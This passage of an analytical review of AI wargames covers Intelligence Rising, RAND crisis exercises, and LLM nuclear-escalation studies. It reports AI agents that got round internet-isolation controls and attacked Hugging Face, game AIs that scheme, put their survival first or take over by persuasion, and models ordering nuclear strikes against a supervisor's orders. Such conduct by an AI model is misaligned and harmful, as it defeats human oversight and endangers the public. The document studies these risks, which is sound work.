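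Avin and colleagues reported in 2020, before the 43 games, that cooperation on safety was often necessary for a good result, and that it was easier if it began early or if players recognised a common threat. The 43 games are consistent with that view, but the same people designed, judged and interpreted both sets of games. Coordinating is also easier for four teams in one room than for real negotiators. The designers added other kinds of actor in early games and found that those without advanced research or direct power over it rarely changed the outcome. Yet Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the small role of start-ups as a weakness of the game, because start-ups have produced much of the leading AI.

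Some of the other recurring patterns follow largely from the game's rules. Government teams reacted to problems instead of anticipating them, and global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, had often dropped to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. The designers deliberately built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. Teams also tried to accumulate power and budget, which is one of the ways to win.

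American elections, held every two turns, also disrupted the games. When power passed from a Democrat to a Republican, agreements tended to collapse and games tended to end badly. Gruetzemacher told Axios in 2025 that race conditions were very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. The games only weakly support this, because the facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch from portraying a president of one party to one of the other. Players came mainly from Europe and the United States, so their fairly responsible portrayal of China is also hard to interpret.

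Separating the effects of the rules from those of the players would require comparing games played under different rules. For example, half of the groups could play with reliable verification and half without, or some could play with six-month turns. The 43 games included no such comparison. The facilitators made small changes and ran sessions both online and in person, but they pooled all the sessions in the analysis.

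### The facilitator as a player

War gamers have argued for two centuries about how much freedom a referee should have. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) traces the dispute to Kriegsspiel, the Prussian military game. In the 1820s, its umpires used tables and dice to decide the effect of cannon fire on infantry. By the 1870s, many used their own judgement instead because the tables were too slow. In rigid adjudication the rules determine the result, in free adjudication the referee does, and in semi-rigid adjudication the referee may overrule the rules. Intelligence Rising mixes these methods, using set rules and dice for research and relying heavily on the referee's judgement for everything players invent.

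Free judgement is most needed on novel problems, where there is little experience or data, but Downes-Martin (2013) argues in *Adjudication* that common methods become unreliable there. He attributes this partly to the mistaken belief that referees are impartial controllers, when they are really the dominant players. An umpire who rules on a tank battle can draw on past battles, but no past case shows what happens when a government nationalises a company that is months from building radically transformative AI.

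Epstein used AI judges to measure how much a referee's freedom matters. He took 378 player actions from nine games of an AI-refereed exercise, kept the dice rolls fixed and had the judges set the difficulty of each action. When a judge could only adjust a number from the rulebook, running it a second time changed 3 to 6 percent of the outcomes. When the judge set the number itself, a second run changed 14 to 16 percent. Totals can hide such changes. For example, a panel of four judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successful actions changed by only 8. One of the exercise's published findings rested on just 15 rulings, so most of the judges, and every repeat run, changed how often it appeared.

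The percentages don't carry over to human facilitators, and the preprint has not been peer-reviewed. Epstein also measured only whether the rulings were consistent, not whether they were right. But the experiment helps show how a storyline can depend on a handful of decisions, especially when one failed cyberattack can either start a crisis or pass unnoticed.

The designers have long known about the problem. Avin and colleagues wrote that outcomes in the unstructured games depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", their own picture of how AI and politics work. They tried to improve that picture by following the research. After each game they held a debrief, where they revealed what had happened in secret and players recorded any disagreement with the rulings. Even in the later version, facilitators differed on questions such as how to resolve a nationalisation or how safe an advanced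 system was.

With three facilitators and 43 games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues could have checked whether one facilitator's games ended in war more often than another's. They don't report such a comparison, and the missing forms would have made it difficult. Epstein recommends giving written reasons for each ruling, using panels of judges and changing the referee from time to time. Games run independently of Intelligence Rising, such as those by RAND and the forecasting group AI Futures Project, offer another check.

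### What the game is for

CSER says Intelligence Rising is meant to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible to its audience, to pass on lessons from AI governance research, and to study how that audience thinks about conflict and long-term choices. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it as primarily educational but also useful for exploring plausible futures. In 2025 Gruetzemacher told Axios that he wanted to bring the game to Washington and persuade officials that developing AI responsibly requires some coordination. A game built to convey the danger of a race will tend to produce dangerous races, so its results cannot be a neutral test of whether races are dangerous.

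Some evidence supports role-play as a forecasting method. Avin and colleagues cite research in which experts and novices both did badly at predicting decisions in real conflicts when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Groups that took on the roles and interacted predicted the decisions much more accurately. Researchers could score those predictions because they knew how the conflicts had ended. Forecasts of an AI race can't yet be scored this way, and in Intelligence Rising the facilitator must also supply the technology and its consequences.

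The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, partly to startle players and partly so that the political setting would still be familiar when the most advanced AI arrived. They later found that actual progress had been closer to the game's pace than to their own estimates. This is not evidence for the game's storylines about spies and wars.

The facilitators believe that many players left with a stronger sense of how fast AI could change the world, how much security matters and how easily rivals can frustrate good intentions. They describe this as their impression from talking to players during and just after the games. On its page, CSER promises publications based on surveys before and after play, and the 2025 paper describes a separate study with surveys and interviews as still under way. No evaluation seems to have been published by October 2026,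 so the evidence for an educational benefit is still the facilitators' own account. A convincing evaluation would need to compare players with similar people who had spent the same four hours on something else, such as a lecture on AI risk.

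## RAND's crisis exercises and other tabletop games

Players of Intelligence Rising shape an AI race over roughly a decade, whereas players in RAND's exercises start after something has gone wrong and decide only what the American government should do next. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain that RAND starts there because they think the government is unlikely to deal with AGI mainly through policies made in advance. AGI's effects could be very large, but nobody knows what form they will take. They expect policy to develop through crises, and they want to find out beforehand what officials would need in one.

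RAND calls these "Day After AGI" exercises, a name taken from an older RAND method. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, without preparation. They usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President on security, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Each player represents a department's interests but need not imitate the person who runs it. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. They discuss what it means, consider options that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend a course to the President. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they repeat these steps. The facilitator then asks how their earlier choices look in hindsight. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented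 the crisis.

RAND writes both turns beforehand, so the players' advice in the first turn doesn't alter the second. Facilitators don't have to decide whether a cyberattack succeeds, which avoids much of the problem of facilitator judgement in Intelligence Rising. But the exercise also can't show whether any of the advice would have worked. It simulates only the players' meeting, and its data are notes of what they said there. Analysts search the notes for the judgements that decisions depended on, the capabilities the players wanted and the plans they wished already existed.

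In October 2025 Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, wrote that the team had run 52 of them over the previous year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. That works out at 13 or 14 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* later put the number of simulations in the hundreds.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario about a race with China. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company claims that its system has crossed a threshold amounting to AGI, and it asks the government for direct support.

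The players had to judge technical claims they could not check, such as whether China could reach AGI in a year or whether the company had really built it, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims itself. They also debated what was holding American companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw a chance to help the companies by giving them access to sensitive or even classified data.

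The players disagreed mainly about what China would gain by reaching AGI first. Those who believed that AGI gives a first-mover advantage wanted an aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that would help American AI but could destabilise relations with China. Other players worried more about AI's threat to humanity than about falling behind, and were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China.

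The race models described earlier take as given how bad losing would be. In the 2013 model, for example, all teams mind losing equally. In Two Moonshots, players on the same side disagreed about this despite having the same briefing. They also disagreed about how much time they had, because they meant different things by AGI. In RAND's paper on the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation depends on how both governments judge the race. But the exercises suggest that a government might not reach a settled view, which would make it hard for its rival to know which game they were playing.

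A two-hour discussion can't show whether a first-mover advantage would last. Predd and colleagues leave that question open, and report that players wanted the government to be able to answer it quickly.

### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack strikes autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through the world's digital systems and have started to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

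The players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | Part they wanted China to play |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Member of the coalition |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Close partner |

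The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it to cooperate closely against a rogue AI. Players in all four exercises therefore suggested investing in ways to analyse AI-enabled attacks and trace their source quickly.

Attribution became so prominent partly because of the scenario's design. RAND didn't tell the players who was responsible, and one of the decisions it gave them was how to respond to that uncertainty. The players' preference for incompatible responses to different suspects is more informative, because they could have settled on one response that suited every suspect.

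The players found some measures worth taking whoever was responsible for the attack, which Smith and colleagues call no-regret options. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. The players doubted that the government could shut down such machines widely, because it would need to know which ones were in use and get help from their manufacturers, some of them foreign. Some players wanted shutdown switches built into the machines, since a switch that works over a network might fail once an attacker controls the network.

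In the second turn, every group wanted to counterattack but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. All four groups thought cooperation with China would be vital, and that a private channel for discussing rogue AI would be easier to set up before a crisis. Two groups discussed what civilians should do, and neither reached agreement. Some players thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others replied that civilians could destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

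Of the 50 people in the four groups, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth group was all officials, and nine of the 12 players in the third were junior analysts. The exercises therefore show how informed people reason about such a crisis more than how a real Principals Committee would behave, though Smith and colleagues sought a variety of backgrounds because the subject is so uncertain.

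### The Hugging Face intrusion

A real intrusion in July 2026 offers a partial check on the attribution finding. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had accessed some of its internal datasets and credentials. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the entire intrusion. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* noted that the company did not yet know which language model powered the agents, or whether the attackers had used a commercial service or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

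*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Still unaware of this, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask about the attack. On 19 July it discovered an attack on its internal systems, connected it to a cybersecurity test of its models and began revoking the affected credentials. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke some Hugging Face credentials it had found during its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

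OpenAI confirmed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models had got round the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. It attributed the incident mainly to an unreleased research model and said the models had been running with reduced safeguards.

The Hugging Face case supports the players' view that attribution would be hard. The company recognised early on that AI agents were responsible, but four days after its announcement it still did not know whose they were. In Robot Insurgency, the answer to who was responsible is "uncontrolled AI agents", but at Hugging Face that answer did not establish whether criminals, a state or a company's own test had set the agents going. Some of RAND's players anticipated this problem and wanted a way to trace an agent's owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

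But the four days are a poor guide to how long attribution would take in the cases the players feared most. OpenAI had noticed trouble in its own systems and was willing to talk to the victim, whereas a hostile government would have kept quiet. Knowing the culprit also did not reveal the size of the attack. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), investigators at METR, an AI research institute, later found that about 700 agents, not one or two, had attacked Hugging Face over six days.

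The case does not confirm the more important part of RAND's finding, that the right response depends on who is responsible. The intruders took data and credentials but did not disable power stations, so the incident was much less serious than RAND's scenario. Hugging Face had revoked the credentials OpenAI asked about before either company knew whose agents had taken them. This was a no-regret measure in RAND's sense, and it is evidence that some useful responses can come before attribution, but it can't show how a government would act if people had died and China was the main suspect.

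While investigating the breach, Hugging Face also met an obstacle to the rapid AI analysis that RAND's players wanted. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading AI models, but their safety guardrails blocked work on malware. It then used GLM, an open-weight model. A government planning to rely on commercial models in a crisis would need to arrange suitable access in advance.

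Smith and colleagues chose the scenario in Robot Insurgency because a loss of control over AI could do great harm. They did not estimate how likely it was, so the exercise should not be counted as a successful forecast.

### Pandemics, companies and European cabinets

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. RAND ran it ten times with 119 participants. The players disagreed about whether AI merely makes existing biological threats worse or changes them fundamentally. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This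 is easier to defend than most of the other proposals because it would also help against a natural pandemic, so the case for it doesn't depend on settling the disagreement about AI.

*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five other exercises, interviews and a literature review to study what businesses and civil society can do about AI risk. It recommends, for example, that AI developers set up formal routes for reporting dangers to senior managers, and that large customers, investors and insurers reward careful developers. The exercises can't test whether such rewards would work, and neither could Yuan and colleagues' simulation, in which insurers never ask for safer practices. The proposals are best read as the judgement of well-informed people.

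RAND also ran exercises in Europe, in a joint programme with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded its developer. In the second turn, a competitor's open-weight model appeared with equal capabilities and few safety constraints. The government then lost what influence it had over FlowGPT's developer, because restricting one company's product would no longer stop the attacks.

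Players in these exercises debated whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis when they could have been responding to them, so they wanted governments to agree in advance on thresholds for declaring one. They also found it hard to act against a company that the state had promoted, because that meant admitting a failure of their own. To assess FlowGPT's dangers, they had to rely on its developer, which had an interest in playing them down. They thought governments could use public funding and contracts to make developers share more information.

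The designers built the conflict of interest over FlowGPT into the scenario, so its appearance in all three countries is unsurprising. The conflict is still a useful complement to *Trust AI Regulation?*, the model by Alalawi and colleagues in which regulators cut corners because enforcement costs them money. It gave ministers in the European exercises a different reason to hesitate, which a larger enforcement budget would not remove.

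### What repeated runs add

A single group can easily miss something important. In Robot Insurgency, only one of the four groups pointed out that the rogue AI would probably have compromised the world's telecommunications by the second turn. This was a serious problem because the players' plans relied on coordinating with companies and other countries. If each group has a 25 percent chance of noticing a given problem, a single run will miss it 75 percent of the time, four runs 32 percent of the time and ten runs 6 percent of the time. The short format makes it practical to repeat the game.

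Running four exercises also let Smith and colleagues report whether a point came up in all of them, in two or in one, which is more precise than the "most games" and "quite a few games" in the study of Intelligence Rising. These counts are less useful as a measure of importance, because the groups heard almost the same briefing and received similar options from their fictional staffs, so their agreement may partly reflect those materials. The analysts also had to infer concerns that nobody stated outright, and Smith and colleagues do not report whether a separate team reading the same notes would have produced the same list.

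RAND makes modest claims for its exercises. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues call their results an initial view, say that their list of capabilities is not exhaustive, and plan to wait for many more runs before judging which policies are best. They also propose more informative runs in which some players could trace the attack quickly. If those players still disagreed about how to respond, faster attribution would be less useful than the first four groups thought.

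### Games in which someone plays the AI

RAND's players never have to negotiate with the rogue AI because nobody plays it, but in the AI Futures Project's exercises someone does. In these exercises, AI advances at the same pace as in *AI 2027*, the group's scenario in which AI systems speed up their own development and become superhuman by the end of 2027. The players choose what people and AI systems do.

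In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in a game with about a dozen people. Others played the American President, his chief of staff and a single role representing everyone who works on AI safety. Each round lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable. Adler began by rolling dice to determine the AI's values, which produced an AI that was not malicious but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good if it had to choose.

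With a person playing the AI, it can bargain, deceive and exploit quarrels between people, none of which the developers in the mathematical models face. But Adler points out that a superintelligence would make better plans than he could, which suggests that the game understates the danger. The dice could overstate it, because the designers decide how many of the possible results produce a hostile or selfish AI. The other players also know that the AI may be plotting against them, so they may be more suspicious than real officials would be.

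Another player compared two of the group's games in an online post. In one, an American government that was unusually competent and worried about AI led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the other, the Chinese government had those qualities instead of the American one, and the AIs won easily. The player thought China had too little computing power and influence to make the United States accept a pause, though at least one other participant thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal. The same player found that AIs could come close to taking over by persuasion alone, well before they were superhuman at it, but doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the games.

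Between the two games, the organisers changed which government was worried and competent, which resembles the comparison missing from the 43 Intelligence Rising games. But two games are far too few to separate the effect of that change from differences in how people played. By October 2026 the AI Futures Project did not seem to have published a systematic record of its exercises, and without one, we can't reliably tell even how often the AI wins.

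On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise in which members of two House of Representatives committees defended American transport and logistics during a crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent called Red Kraken played China. Each side distributed tokens among ten possible targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software, and won a target by having three more tokens there than its opponent. CSIS's *Red Kraken* reports that the agent first concentrated on West Coast ports, then moved towards logistics software and other services that the Americans had left exposed.

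Much of that pattern comes from the rules. The agent could see where the Americans had put their defences before it chose its targets. If each side had 20 tokens and the Americans placed two on every target, an attacker could put five on each of four targets and win all four, even if it knew nothing about China.

CSIS considers the game a demonstration of how well a trained agent can imitate Beijing, and notes that the attacks resembled real Chinese operations. Some resemblance was to be expected, because the designers had trained the agent, Red Kraken, on more than 150 documented Chinese operations. A fairer test would compare its attacks with Chinese operations that came to light after its training ended.

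## Language models playing national leaders

In the CSIS exercise, an AI agent played one side against people, but other researchers have let language models play every side. Each model leads a country in a crisis and each turn chooses from a menu of actions that may range from talks to a nuclear strike. Researchers score each action by its severity to measure escalation, the shift from milder actions to more violent ones.

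In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested five models in their wargame, where another language model described the consequences of each nation's actions. According to Fujimoto and Benz's *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions outnumbered escalating ones, but all five models escalated early on, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Fujimoto and Benz add that in 2025 Xu and co-authors found similar behaviour in 12 later models, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

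Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared language models with national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions. The models agreed with the experts on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model. How aggressively a model played also depended on whether the researchers asked it to write out a discussion between the players or only to state what the team would do. Telling the models about the players' backgrounds did not make them reproduce the differences between real players.

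### Payne's nuclear crises

In February 2026 Payne, a professor at King's College London, published a study of a tournament between Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all three, as well as the models in the two 2024 studies. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, one player led State Alpha, which had 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, and the other led State Beta, which had 347 warheads and 140 divisions. Payne based the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

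Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action. The announcement could be a bluff, and neither side saw the other's choice before making its own. The 30 options formed a ladder, each with a numerical value that the models could not see. The ladder ran from complete surrender (−95) to strategic nuclear war (1,000), meaning an attack on the rival's capital and population centres. The steps between included a return to pre-crisis positions (0), all-out conventional war (100) and a tactical nuclear strike on a military target (450).

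The side that chose the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a lead of five points won the game outright. At nuclear levels, an accident could push an action up by one to three rungs, and only the side that had the accident knew the increase was unintended.

The table gives the share of games in which each model reached or passed four thresholds.

| Threshold | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
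|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic attack (850) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side passed the tactical threshold in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling.

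The share of games with an actual nuclear strike could be lower than 95 percent, and a separate count of strikes would show whether it is. Payne counts every action valued at 450 or more as tactical nuclear use, but the options at 850 and 950 are threats to attack cities and preparations for an attack. A model that jumped straight from conventional war to such a threat would count as having used nuclear weapons. In one game, Claude chose the strategic threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use". King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes the 95 percent as threats of nuclear strikes. But Payne told the news site Axios that the models routinely used battlefield nuclear weapons, according to *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

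The table also includes accidental escalation. GPT-5.2 never chose strategic nuclear war (1,000), but it chose options valued at 725 and 950, and accidents raised both to 1,000. Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, and it did so once, on the fourth turn of a game whose briefing warned of an imminent nuclear attack.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when it was losing. The mildest option any model chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, in 7 percent of moves. Payne suggests that training may make it hard for models to give in, or that they treat every concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the scoring rules, a concession lost territory unless the rival conceded at least as much, and avoiding a war earned no credit.

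Nuclear moves rarely made a rival back down. The rival de-escalated 25 percent of the time after a move at any nuclear level, including signalling. For moves valued at 450 or more, Payne gives 18 percent in the main text but 14 percent (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix.

### What deadlines changed

Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, stated in the briefing. The other nine could run for 40 turns. Against other models, Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of its six with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of its eight with a deadline. GPT-5.2 passed the tactical threshold in one of six open-ended games, counting both sides of its game against itself, and in all eight games with a deadline.

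GPT-5.2's written reasons fit this pattern. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that "there is no future turn to recover" and chose a tactical nuclear strike, which won the game. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe without time pressure may become dangerous under it. He suspects that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that imminent defeat could override, but says he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI.

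The deadline may not be the only cause, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. One briefing said that success required "decisive nuclear action", and another said that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was the nation's destruction. This wording cannot be the whole explanation, since the briefing for the mineral contest did not mention nuclear weapons. But that contest gave the whole prize to whoever held more territory at the end, which gave players another reason to gamble.

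Payne admits that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. He says that in earlier rounds, GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in the first-strike scenario when the program did not enforce the deadline. That is the right kind of comparison, but he gives no figures for it, and none of his 21 games used an open-ended version of that scenario.

### A simpler game with one change at a time

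*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) models a security dilemma, in which states that would both prefer peace may attack because each fears that the other will attack first. The game is simple enough to change one feature at a time. In each period, two players simultaneously choose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player are attacking a rival that does nothing, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing.

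In the basic version, the players do not know how long the game will last. The first variation adds a third player, the second tells the players the game will last exactly ten periods, and the third lets them send public messages. Chupilkin ran each version 20 times with each of four models, for 320 games in all. The table shows the share of games that ended in war. The rates for individual models are calculated from his published averages.

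| Model | Basic game | Third player | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

A third player raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. Some of that rise came simply from having one more player who might attack. If the players had attacked independently and as readily as in the basic game, the war rate would have risen only to about 71 percent. But individual players also attacked more often, 62 percent of them in the three-player game compared with 49 percent in the basic game.

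When the models knew the end date, war broke out every time. No version of the game lasted more than ten periods, so the only difference was what the models knew. Their written reasons often followed a textbook argument called backward induction. In the tenth period there is no future peace to protect, so attacking is the better choice whatever the rival does. If both players will attack in the tenth period, restraint in the ninth gains nothing, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. In 60 of the 80 games, war broke out in the first period.

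The timing of the wars casts doubt on Chupilkin's view that messages reduced war by helping players build trust. Players could not read each other's messages until the second period, and almost all the wars had begun by then. War broke out in the first period in 51 of the 80 basic games and 33 of the 80 games with messages, a difference that accounts for the entire fall in wars. The models must therefore have been reacting to the existence of a message channel or to the changed instructions. Trust may have helped keep the peace afterwards, but peace rarely broke down after the first period in the basic game either.

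In Chupilkin's games, GPT-5 was the most warlike model and Claude Sonnet the most peaceful. In Payne's open-ended games, Claude was hawkish and GPT-5.2 was passive. The studies used different versions of the models, but the reversal is still a good reason not to treat a model's behaviour in one game as a stable personality. A known endpoint had a more consistent effect, making the most restrained model in each study aggressive. The two games have little else in common, so this agreement makes Payne's deadline result more credible.

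### Comparing the models with people

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of business students at American universities, whereas neither Payne nor Chupilkin had people play the same game as the models. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus. The four scenarios covered the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and an American wildfire. In each round, a player chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options.

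In the first round, the models' choices matched the students' between 25 percent (Grok) and 54 percent (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, they matched only 16 to 33 percent of the time. Choosing at random from the available options would match 17 to 33 percent of the time, so no model clearly did better than chance in the second round.

Agreement fell in the second round partly because the wildfire scenario, in which models and students agreed most, had only one round. The figures are also hard to interpret without knowing how often two groups of students in the same role would agree with each other. If they agreed only a third of the time, a model could hardly do better. Students are a weaker standard, too, than the experts in Lamparth and colleagues' study.

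Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round, but the models justified their choices mainly by citing stability, cooperation and reducing risk, and said little about defeating an adversary. Payne's models wrote at length about breaking a rival's resolve. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks, since Payne's was a contest for territory between nuclear powers and the other was a training exercise in diplomacy.

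### From the game to a real crisis

A model can take its wording from its briefing. Payne's profile of the leader of State Beta called him unpredictable and described his decision style as "intuitive with bravado". Gemini then wrote that its "intuitive with bravado" style was a tool it used on purpose. Payne presents this as evidence of strategic self-awareness, but the wording came from the profile and so is not informative. The profile doesn't explain everything, though. Both models played both leaders, yet Gemini invoked unpredictability as a strategy in 29 percent of its turns and GPT-5.2 never did, so the difference between them is informative.

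The usual way to test whether a result depends on the prompt's wording is to repeat the study with different wording. Chupilkin argues that no one can define the full set of possible prompts to sample from, and that even small changes of wording may create a different experiment. That is a fair reason not to demand identical results from every prompt, but ten careful paraphrases of the same rules would still show whether 65 percent is typical. First-period attacks changed sharply when he added a message channel, which suggests that it matters whether the figure is typical.

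The list of actions that players can choose from limits what researchers can find. Chupilkin's players could not arm themselves, call in an ally or wait for better information. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 crisis simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models chose some civilian targets. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The comparison between models is useful because they faced the same options. The absolute numbers are less informative about a real campaign, in which military lawyers might remove such targets from the list before a commander saw it.

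Models may also behave differently when they recognise a game. Chupilkin's prompt told them they were in a "repeated strategic game", and they responded with terms from game theory. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 justified a nuclear campaign by noting that it was behind on territory, "the only victory metric". A real leader would also have to govern the country afterwards. Nobody knows whether the same models would be more careful if they believed the crisis was real. Their written reasons can't settle this, because the models produce them under the same instructions as the moves.

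People also take risks in games that they would avoid in life. Payne contrasts his models with human leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, but those leaders were not playing a game. A fairer comparison would be with people playing the same 21 games under the same rules. If they also used nuclear weapons in most of the games, that would suggest the models did so more because of the game's design than because of anything particular to the models.

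A model that behaved in a real crisis as it did in the simulations could do harm only if someone gave it influence. Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Drinkall distinguishes chatbots that advise commanders, systems that propose plans but can't carry them out, and agents with authority to act. He lists American defence contracts for planning and decision support, including Thunderforge, a project begun in 2025 to draft military plans and test them in simulated wargames, with human oversight. Fujimoto and Benz write that an American programme to speed up military decisions with AI also aims to integrate nuclear command and communications. Neither Drinkall nor Fujimoto and Benz describe a plan to let a model order a launch.

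Most of these simulations give models an authority that governments have not given them. The more likely danger is bad advice, and its effect depends on whether officials follow it. An experiment could test this by giving a model's recommendations to half of a group of human players and comparing the two halves' decisions. Until such an experiment is run, the games are most useful for screening models. If a model becomes aggressive when its briefing includes a deadline, a defence ministry should know that before using it for crisis planning, even if the game is artificial.

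### An amateur simulation of the AI race

The studies above concern AI in conflicts between states. *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L, 2026), an online post, describes an attempt to apply the same method to the race to build AI. Claude, GPT, Gemini and a DeepSeek model each play the company that made them. The companies buy computing power, invest, lobby governments and try to weaken one another. The United States and China are background players. Their resources follow set rules, and a panel of three language models adjusts their values, such as tolerance of risk, every year.

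The two developers ran the simulation dozens of times, with each run covering three simulated years. They report that overall prosperity scores were higher when the companies could exchange messages, and that Claude improved its position most.

The project provides little evidence about a real race. Its developers give no statistical analysis, and they obtained some of the starting values by asking language models. Claude, GPT and Gemini also form the panel that judges how well each company behaved, so three of the four players come from the same model families as the judges. The results depended heavily on how much weight those judgements had in the final score. Players can't choose to do safety research, and the published rules include no chance of an AI disaster, so the simulation can't represent the trade-off between speed and safety at the centre of the race models. The developers call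 it a proof of concept and ask for longer runs, better starting values and ways for companies to make safety commitments that others can verify.

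## Simulating how fast AI progress could run

Most of the studies described so far take the pace of AI progress as given. In Intelligence Rising, the designers chose how quickly teams could develop new technologies, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm's top speed never changes. Growth models of AI are attempts to calculate the pace. The pace matters for risk because safety research and legislation take time. Suppose a government needs a year to pass a law on AI, and during that year AI advances as far as it used to in three. The law will then apply to systems two years more advanced than its drafters expected.

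Fast progress also makes small leads larger. At triple speed, a company three months ahead of its rival would be ahead by what used to be nine months of work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn of both effects in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

### The feedback loop

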